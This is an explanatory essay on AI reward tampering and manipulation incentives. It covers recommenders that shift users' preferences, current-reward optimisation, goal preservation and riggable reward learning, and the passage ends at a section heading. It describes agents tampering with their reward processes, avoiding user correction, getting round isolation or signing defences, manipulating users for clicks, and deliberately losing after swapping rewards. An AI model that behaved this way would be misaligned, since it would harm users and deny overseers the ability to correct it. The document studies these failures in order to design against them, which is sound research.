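An ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. A system that predicts clicks as if the user's opinions could not change shows cats, because the initial click probability is 40 percent for pandas and 50 percent for cats, and the user's opinion of pandas stays the same. If the initial probability for pandas is 55 percent instead, the same system shows pandas because they start out more popular, and the user becomes just as fond of them as if the system had been optimising for that. The system has no control incentive on the user's opinion in either case. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces a broader term, "impact incentive", which also covers variables that optimal behaviour changes as a predictable side effect.

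Armstrong and Gorman themselves argue that such coincidences can also defeat the safeguard. They describe a mobile game whose algorithm chooses opponents for new players and which earns money when players buy weapons. The algorithm could manipulate a beginner by matching them with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, so that the beginner blames the defeat on not having it. To discourage this, designers could make the algorithm predict what the beginner would buy if the match had left their ranking of the weapons unchanged.

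The safeguard works when the choice is between an ordinary longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The beginner learns from either match that swords are useful, so the matches differ only in their effect on the ranking. With the ranking held fixed, the algorithm predicts that the beginner will buy the cheaper sword. If the expensive weapon is a mace, however, a beginner who loses to it both comes to rate maces more highly and learns how to fight with one.

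| Opponent's weapon | Beginner's ranking | Beginner's knowledge | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Unchanged | How to use a sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Favours the mace | How to use a mace | Mace |

The algorithm has to predict what a beginner would buy if they knew how to use a mace but had kept their original ranking, and its data includes no such beginner. If it has learned that rankings determine purchases, it predicts a longsword and the safeguard works. But it may instead have learned that knowledge determines purchases, which fits the data equally well. It then predicts a mace and behaves as if there were no safeguard.

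Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the knowledge K and the ranking R, it is

I(K; R) = Σ P(k, r) log₂ [P(k, r) / (P(k) P(r))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of k and r. If half of the beginners meet each weapon, the two combinations in the table each have a probability of 1/2, where independent variables would give 1/4. The mutual information is then 2 × 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which means that the knowledge reveals the ranking completely. With the two swords, everybody learns the same thing and the mutual information is 0.

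More data would not necessarily help, because the few players who learn about maces and keep their old ranking may be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then use the artist's behavior to choose opponents for everybody.

A researcher who helped develop the theory of control incentives replied that the theory does not rule out influence as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than this suggests, since an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues propose checking for this problem by measuring the mutual information between the delicate state and the utility. For a recommender, though, this will rarely be zero, because the clicks it learns from are useful largely because they reveal users' tastes.

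### Putting the reward process out of reach

Designers can also leave the incentive in place and try to keep the agent away from its reward process. Kumar and colleagues describe cases in which this can work. In ordinary simulators, the agent's actions affect only the simulated world, while the reward arrives through a separate channel. Engineers often keep a robot physically apart from the machines that calculate its reward. Training only on data collected in advance also limits tampering, because an agent cannot influence feedback that already exists. But Kumar and colleagues expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, so each version of the agent can influence the next version's data.

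Cryptography can protect only part of the reward process. If the scoring program signs every reward with a secret key, an agent without the key cannot forge a reward on its way to the training algorithm. The training algorithm can use the signature to check where a reward came from, but not whether it is correct. If a cleaning robot fooled the scoring program by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the reward would still have a valid signature. A recommender's reward process includes its users, and nobody can isolate them from the recommender because it has to show them content.

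Checking for tampering afterwards can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly changes the function that computes the firm's profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, so the firm could believe it owns $1 million of assets that would sell for only $10. Regularly selling everything would expose the error, but would cost more than any firm would want to pay.

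Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to scale indefinitely with an agent's capabilities, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They have not proved this, but there is good reason to think so, since the agent needs to find only one route to the reward process that the designers failed to close. According to Kumar and colleagues, a more capable agent will also recognise more easily when tampering would be to its advantage.

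Isolation is still useful against present systems. In Thaman's benchmark, stricter checks and limited file access prevented most exploits. But isolation does not remove the agent's incentive to tamper, so the defence has to improve whenever the agent does.

### Models that retraining leaves unchanged

In the theory of performative prediction, "stable" describes a model rather than the people it affects. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it considers them risky. The high rate then makes the applicant more likely to default.

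Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a data point Z. A model is performatively stable if

θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ),

and performatively optimal if

θ_PO = arg min_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is scored on the data that it would produce. The search for an optimal model can therefore lower the loss by changing the world as well as by predicting it better.

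Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With squared error as the loss, the solutions are

θ_PS = μ / (1 − ε) and θ_PO = μ / (1 − 2ε).

When μ = ε = 0.2 and θ = 0, so that the model adds no influence, a coin with X = +1 lands heads 70 percent of the time.

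| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The performatively optimal model makes less accurate predictions than the performatively stable one but has a lower loss, because it biases the coin further and makes it more predictable. A recommender that narrows its users' tastes lowers its loss in the same way. The performatively stable model is not chosen for making the coin more predictable, but it still moves the coin's bias from 70 to 75 percent.

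In this example, repeated retraining leads to the stable model. Starting from θ = 0, each round sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × its previous value, which gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens generally if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that there is only one stable model under these conditions.

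People with changeable tastes may not meet those conditions. Suppose a platform always shows a user either topic A or topic B, and the user's tastes adjust to what they see and then stabilize. When the platform retrains, it estimates how often the user would click on each topic and picks the one with the higher estimate. The numbers are again invented.

| Topic always shown | Clicks on A, once tastes have settled | Clicks on B, once tastes have settled | Choice after retraining |
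|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | A |
| B | 20% | 70% | B |

Always showing A and always showing B are both performatively stable. Whichever the platform starts with, that choice will look best in the data it collects, and those data won't show what the user liked at the outset. But only always showing B is performatively optimal. A recommender with a long horizon could therefore gain by converting a user from A to B, even though always showing A is stable, because it would lose clicks only during the conversion.

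Sometimes no single model is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts 0.5 or less, and 0 if it predicts more. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The paper shows that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. In this example, a system that switches evenly between predicting 0.50 and 0.51 has an average squared error of about 0.255, while the best fixed prediction on the same outcomes has an error of 0.25.

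Their main theorem covers any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. As the rounds go on, an even mixture of the models the algorithm has used becomes performatively stable, no matter how those models affect the population. This eases the worry about a runaway cycle of retraining. But performative stability is not evidence that an algorithm has left users unchanged, since the algorithm can reach it however strongly it changes them.

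### Holding preferences still

One could instead ask the system to keep its users' preferences where they are. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study this goal in a model where a user's preferences p and an item q are both arrows of length 1, and each dimension stands for an attribute such as a genre. The user's affinity for the item is p · q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. After the user sees item q_t, their preferences become

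p_t + η (p_t · q_t) q_t,

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

If the system recommends the same item every time, the tangent of the angle between the user and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η at each step. With η = 0.1, the affinity of a user who starts 60 degrees away rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after 10 recommendations and 0.995 after 30. The system can therefore easily get high ratings by repeating almost any item that the user mildly likes. Users who began with different tastes near the same item lose those differences, an effect that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

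One proposal is to reward the system for stationary preferences, measured by p_t · p_0, the agreement between the user's present and initial preferences. The obvious policy, always showing the item closest to the user's initial tastes, earns the full reward only if the match is exact. If the closest item is 20 degrees away, the user's preferences end up 20 degrees from where they started, and the system loses about 0.06 of the possible reward at every later step.

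Mixing items at random can do better. Suppose the catalogue has one item 20 degrees to the left of the user's tastes and another 20 degrees to the right. Showing each half of the time makes their pulls cancel out on average. The same mixture fails if the items are 50 degrees away on either side, because each item then lies more along the line at right angles to the user's tastes than along the tastes themselves. Dean and Morgenstern work out in general which catalogues are rich enough for mixing to work. Their guarantee also requires users to become less impressionable over time, since otherwise each recommendation keeps shifting their preferences. The system must also know the user's initial preferences, and the only way to learn them may be to make recommendations, which change them.

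Users' preferences in this model stay fixed only because the system keeps steering them. They drift whenever it stops balancing its recommendations, so they are not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Dean and Morgenstern's method can also lead users to any other set of tastes that the catalogue allows, which makes it as useful to a manipulator as to a designer who wants to avoid manipulation. A system with this reward also has an incentive to control preferences, which designers of delicate-state methods want to remove.

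### Experiments on real feeds

Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. Several field experiments are relevant to this hypothesis, although they tested political attitudes rather than tastes in content.

Two of these experiments took place on Facebook around the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reduced what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025)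 used a purpose-built site that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and varied how one-sided its recommendations were.

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*).

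| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook | About 23,400 | 3 months | No significant change in polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | About 23,400 | 3 months | No measurable change; effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube-like site | Nearly 9,000 | Short viewing sessions | Limited |
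| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Nearly 5,000 | 7 weeks | Conservative shift after switching to the algorithmic feed |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | About 1,250 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of feeling towards the other party |

The Facebook results fit the stability hypothesis. The chronological feed considerably reduced the time people spent on the platform but hardly changed their politics. The results from X count against the hypothesis, at least for some opinions and some users.

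Piccardi and colleagues came closest to testing deliberate influence, since they chose which posts to move based on the attitude they wanted to study. They found an effect in 10 days, whereas the Facebook experiments found none in three months. The platforms, years and methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results are what one would expect if attitudes were both stable and manipulable.

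Short trials can miss slow changes. Suppose a feed shifts attitudes by 0.05 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out shifts well above this size. If the shifts added up, they would total one standard deviation in five years. They might instead fade, or stop once users got used to the feed, and a three-month trial cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Averages can hide large effects on a few people. If 2 percent of users moved by one standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations. The chatbot in Williams et al. learned to target a minority of this size.

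The trials also changed the feeds of individual participants while most of their friends, and the people who write the posts, carried on as before. An algorithm applied to a whole population might have larger effects, because people influence one another. None of the experiments let a system learn over many months which recommendations change a particular person. A user who isn't affected by a change of feed may still be influenced by a system that has had time to learn what works on them.

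## Judging future outcomes by the present reward function

An agent that is only blocked from accessing its reward process still has an incentive to gain access. Designers can remove this incentive by changing how the agent scores its plans. In current-reward optimisation, the agent judges every future outcome by its current reward function, even outcomes in which that function has changed.

The idea goes back at least to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) lets the program replace even its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. A function that assigns maximum utility to every outcome would normally fail this test, because a machine that adopted it would stop pursuing what the old function rewards.

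### The path that disappears

At step k, a standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

while a current-reward agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The formulas differ only in the subscript of Θ, but the second requires the agent to predict future states and evaluate them with the present reward function. An ordinary agent only receives a reward for the state it is in. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that evaluating future states this way is easiest when the agent knows its reward function.

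In the diagram, every reward the agent tries to maximize with its first action now depends on Θ₁. Removing the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ breaks the path by which a standard agent gains from tampering (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). The arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ remains because the agent can still edit the program. The agent would gain from a different Θ₁, but it cannot change Θ₁, which was set before it acted.

The grid of rocks and diamonds, whose starting settings wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds, shows the effect on the agent's scores.

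| Plan | Result in the goal area | Standard agent's score per step | Score per step by the starting function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user | Both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid the user and flip the diamond parameter | The diamond and both rocks | 3 | 1 |
| Visit the user and accept the correction | The diamond | 1 | −1 |

Flipping the parameter was the standard agent's best plan, but it now scores worse than leaving the parameter alone. Unfortunately, accepting the user's correction scores even worse.

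### When the agent expects to change its mind

A current-reward agent can undo its own work. If the user corrects the reward function after the agent has pushed the rocks into the goal area, the agent will judge its next action by the corrected function and push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

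The agent can plan for how a changed reward function would alter its later actions. It starts with the last step, works out what it would do there under each possible reward function, and then moves back one step at a time. This adds the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ to the diagram. Changing the reward function can no longer raise the agent's score directly, but it can still affect the score by changing what the agent does next. Preserving the present function is the surest way to keep the next action in line with it. In the grid, such an agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. This behaviour fits Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if their future selves share it.

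Alternatively, the agent can ignore the coming change and choose each action as if the present reward function would govern all its later actions. It then predicts that it will gather both rocks whether or not it meets the user. Suppose that walking around the user takes two extra steps. The detour delays a reward of 2 points per step, so the agent would lose 4 points and, by its own prediction, gain nothing. It therefore walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. An agent that plans for the change takes the detour despite the same loss, because it expects avoiding the correction to be worth 3 points at every later step.

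The agent that ignores the change behaves well here because its prediction is wrong. It doesn't seek correction either, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go straight to the rocks. It is just as indifferent to harmful changes, and would step on a parameter tile if one were on its shortest route.

In earlier work, Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated this indifference as a fault. Their 2016 paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent both uses its current utility function and anticipates the effects of modifying itself. They imagine a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with "return 1". An agent that scores the future by its future utility function gains by sending the command. An agent that uses its current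 function but ignores the change has no reason to send the command, and its only reason not to is the wasted move. An agent that uses its current function and anticipates the change has a stronger reason not to send the command, because it would then stop trying to win.

The 2016 analysis favours the agent that protects its goals because it includes no user who might need to correct the agent. In their later work, Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The learning algorithm may already determine this choice. SARSA, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can reflect a later change in behaviour. Q-learning assumes the best action will follow, so it may ignore the change.

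The proofs that agents will preserve their utility functions assume ideal reasoning. Bill Hibbard proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will keep its function if it only modifies itself for a strict improvement and the environment can't read or write its program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop the strict-improvement condition and prove that every optimal policy leaves the agent essentially unmodified. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that self-modification is no longer harmless for agents with bounded rationality. This is plausible, since an agent that overrates a harmful change to itself may make it, and the altered agent will then judge the next change.

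### A test with two value functions

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested current-reward optimisation in a version of the grid based on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The agent at first received reward for collecting diamonds, as intended, but it could push a word so that it received reward for collecting rocks instead. There were more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect the rocks.

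The current-reward agent learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. At each step, it maximised whichever one the current rule selected. While the rule favoured diamonds, pushing the word had no value to the agent because it brought no diamond closer to the goal, so the agent did not tamper. It received less observed reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds. If it pushed the word by accident, however, it could switch to collecting rocks.

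The reward function was correct from the start, so the experiment shows only that the agent left a correct function alone. It did not test whether the agent would accept a correction to a faulty one. The designers also told the agent how the words determined the reward, and two value functions covered every possible rule. Designers could not train a separate value function for every setting of a reward function with millions of parameters. Everitt and colleagues expect that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could be converted fairly easily, but that algorithms without one, like the one they tested, may be harder.

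### Three assumptions and how they fail

The claim that the incentive is gone depends on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows that are missing from the diagram:

- The reward function is private to the agent, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative about the world. Once the agent knows the present state and action, the history of its reward functions does not help it predict the next state.
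- It is based on states, so the reward for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the reward function in force then.

An agent's reward function is not private if others can read the agent's code. Suppose a trading partner gives diamonds only to agents whose reward functions also value the partner's interests. An agent that wants diamonds can then do better by its present reward function if it rewrites that function. Everitt and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The incentive remains even if the agent ignores how the rewrite would change its own later behaviour, because the diamonds come from the partner's reaction.

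The second assumption fails if the agent can learn from how people respond to a change in its reward function. A household robot might tamper with its settings to see how its owner repairs them, because the repair could reveal which room the owner plans to use that evening. This is a problem only for an agent that plans for changes to its reward function. An agent that ignores these changes can also assume it will not see its future reward functions, so it expects to learn nothing from them.

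A reward function based on something other than states can directly reward tampering. If the present function gives a point whenever the scoring program reports a high number, an agent that judges outcomes by that function still gains by rewriting the scoring program. A designer could easily make this mistake, because reinforcement-learning agents are usually told to maximise the reward they receive.

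A penalty for self-modification would also break the third assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider such a penalty unnecessary and argue that it could prevent useful modifications, such as an agent rewriting its code to run faster while behaving in essentially the same way. It may be hard to write a penalty that permits only such changes.

### Scoring the whole history

Current-reward optimisation does not stop a cleaning robot from showing its camera a photograph of a clean floor, because the photograph leaves the reward function itself alone. One remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has seen and done:

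R_t = R(O₁, A₁, …, O_t, A_t; Θ_t).

This function can take into account that the robot picked up a photograph before the floor appeared clean. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent only for as long as it has followed that policy. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, the function would give reward only if the agent stepped up, then right, then stopped.

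This proves that a solution exists but doesn't provide a useful one, because a designer who knew the right moves would simply program them. A practical function would have to recognise a completed task however the agent did it, including in ways the designers never thought of. If the environment is random or unknown, the observations must also carry some information about the task, or no policy could complete it reliably.

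History-based rewards cannot replace current-reward optimisation, because once an agent has installed a new reward function, the old one can no longer penalise the change. The two methods work together if the agent uses its present reward function to score each imagined history.

### Scoring the agent's beliefs

Hibbard's paper proposes a different approach to false observations, in which the agent learns a model of its environment and then computes its reward from what the model implies about the world. Falsified observations make the agent less certain about the world, which can reduce its expected reward.

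In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent predicts a value that is either true or false. The value stays the same for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent earns 1 point for each correct prediction, so it can be sure of three points in every four steps and has an even chance of the fourth:

(3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 points per step.

The agent can also overwrite its observation of the value, but it would then have to guess and would average 0.5, so it keeps observing the value. An agent that earned a point whenever its prediction matched its observation could overwrite the observation every time and average 1.

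Another of Hibbard's examples involves a fixed cycle of states with a 1 percent chance of disruption at each step. The agent keeps observing only because these disruptions make the world unpredictable. Without them, an agent that had learned the cycle could predict every state without observing it, and would lose nothing if its view were blocked.

The designers must also specify what to reward before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and letting the agent find the matching part of the model. The description may match no part of the model, or more than one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that errors in the model cause errors in the reward.

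Hibbard offers examples rather than a general proof, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that some utility functions based on the state of the world directly favour self-delusion. For example, a function that assigns high utility to states in which the camera shows a diamond would also assign high utility to showing the camera a photograph of one, even if the agent knew it was a photograph.

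Rewarding beliefs also gives the agent something new to tamper with. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident that a room is clean and records this as (0.9, 0.1), with the number for "clean" first, and its reward is whichever number comes first. If a new predictive model puts "dirty" first, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the room nor the agent's opinion of it has changed.

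Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent judge future outcomes with its present predictive model as well as its present reward function. An agent that plans for changes to its model may want to preserve the model. An agent that ignores those changes has no incentive to influence the model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

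Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the function scores wrongly. The beliefs must also represent progress on the task. A model trained to predict observations does no better by tracking things that will never affect them. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by removing the fakes. Its model therefore predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds, because they may come back into view.

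### A frozen model of the user

A recommender's users act on their preferences, so those preferences are not private to the system. But designers can use a program in place of the user to compute the reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user, because doing so doesn't affect the model's predictions.

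In their diagram, the posts still influence the user's opinion, but no arrow runs from that opinion to the reward, so the system no longer has a control incentive on opinion. It still has one on predicted clicks and therefore still tries to find posts the user would like.

In the earlier example, where political posts agitate the user, a model of the calm user predicts 5 clicks for political posts and 6 for apolitical ones. The system therefore shows apolitical posts and gives up the 8 clicks it could have had from an agitated user.

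The model must predict what the original user would click on, and ordinary click data may not teach it this. If the data come from whole sessions in which political posts agitated people, the model will predict 8 clicks for political posts, and the system will show them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a causal graph to show that when designers train the model on past users' clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to content changes the predicted clicks, so the graph again has a path through the user's reactions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system showed it on its own. But a platform has already influenced the people who have used it for years, so the "original" user is at best the user at the time the designers collected the data.

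A frozen model also can't correct its errors. If it overestimates the appeal of some posts, the system will favour those posts, and the reward will not fall when users ignore them. The system could keep earning the maximum reward while its users lose interest and leave.

The system can still change users' preferences as a side effect of pursuing reward, so it will recommend radicalising posts if the original user would like those most. Farquhar and colleagues also found in their simulation that preferences drift faster when a recommender shows the same topic more often. An accurate recommender does this whether or not it has an incentive to change users' preferences.

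Freezing the model can also keep serving people according to tastes they have outgrown. Retraining on recent clicks would update it, but the system has already influenced the users who made those clicks. A system that optimises only for its present model has no incentive to change users to suit the next one, but its recommendations still affect users as a side effect, and retraining carries those effects into the new model. The incentive can return if the company adds an outer loop that keeps whichever version gets the most real clicks.

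## Learning processes the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function does not resist correction, but it has no reason to seek it either. An agent that learns its reward function from people as it works does have a reason, because it can plan for what they might still teach it. However, if the agent is scored by whichever reward function it ends up with, it can gain by steering what it learns towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

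*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. The example assumes that banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker reward function gives 10 points and the doctor function gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a reward function. The child asks the mother because her answer leads to more reward, and learns nothing from it.

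### Riggable and influenceable learning

Let h_n be a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes in an episode of n steps. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h_n, ρ) of each reward function R after that history. The agent does not know which environment μ it is in, and starts with a prior ξ over the possibilities. It chooses the policy π with the highest value of

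V(π) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R(h_n).

In this formula, R scores the history, and the history is also the evidence used to select R. The agent can therefore raise the value either by producing a history that R scores more highly or by influencing which R is selected.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that for every R and h_n

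P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ).

In words, the environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

A weaker property concerns the average reward function after a history, e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) R. A process is unriggable if, after any partial history h_m, the sum

Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n)

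is the same for every policy π. The agent may still affect which reward function it learns on a particular occasion, but it cannot push the expected result in any direction. Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning by this weaker property, although the methods they recommend also satisfy the stronger one.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true. The class of the child's learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents.

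| The child's belief | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

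The middle case is influenceable because the parents disagree in some worlds. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is the right career after asking the mother, or that medicine is after asking the father, and no fact about that world could make both conclusions correct.

### Certain losses and inverted goals

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose actions that score worse under every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an example in which the child loses 1 point for asking the mother.

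| Parent asked | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function learned | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. An agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice, because it cannot shift the average reward function to make up for the loss. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any riggable process would produce a guaranteed loss of this kind under some relabelling, which replaces the reward functions but leaves the structure of the learning unchanged. A process may therefore be riggable even if it produces no such loss with one set of reward functions.

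An unriggable learning process can still fail in a different way. For example, a coin toss might decide which colour an agent plays in a chess game. If the agent gets white, its reward function gives 1 point when white wins, and if it gets black, 1 point when black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the colours. Each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap and then plays to lose.

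Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and so with the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart's reward functions can be ones that nobody would have chosen. For parents who answer independently, one counterpart uses 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two when they disagree. Designers therefore still have to make sure that the reward function is the right one, even when the agent cannot influence it.

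### Asking the nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning. The money is one step north of the agent and the stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, and before it has asked anyone, it assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

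The standard agent takes its reward function from the first parent it asks. A second agent takes its reward function from what the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. The researchers count the second agent's reward function as the correct one.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Second agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
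| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and random | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random, but always the same | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still has to walk over and hear it, because only her spoken answer changes its reward function. In the second row, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking, because it values a 50% chance of 10 points more than a certain 1 point.

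The third row is the unriggable case. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, it earns 9.7 or 0.7 points, depending on the answer. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and loses 0.3. The four cases are equally likely, so its true reward is

(9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45.

This figure depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent's true reward would be the 5.2 it expects. The experiment shows what happens when an agent can choose among teachers who disagree, but someone still has to decide which teacher is right.

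### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

Designers can make learning uninfluenceable by scoring the agent according to the intended reward function itself, which the agent cannot see, instead of according to its latest estimate. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Its best-known form is a game that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines for a human and a robot. Both receive the reward

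R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is a fixed parameter that only the human observes. Because they share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the rules mention neither.

The robot starts with a prior P(θ) and updates it by Bayes' rule as people provide data:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(data | θ).

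The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the data if θ were the person's true parameter. A robot that corrupted its own data would worsen its estimate of θ without changing θ itself, so it would have nothing to gain.

In the causal influence diagram, the data can affect the reward only by changing what the agent does next. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if the agent has any incentive to influence the data, it is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This conclusion depends on versions of the three assumptions behind current-reward optimisation, applied to the data instead of the reward function.

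In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. If the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want only rocks or only diamonds, it can expect at most 0 points per step without asking, because whatever it gathers is as likely to lose points as to earn them. After asking, it will collect either two rocks or one diamond, for an average of 1.5 points per step. It has no reason to step on the parameter tiles, since it would learn nothing about what the user wants by flipping them. It would also disregard a source that it knew to be unreliable.

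### What the user would have taught

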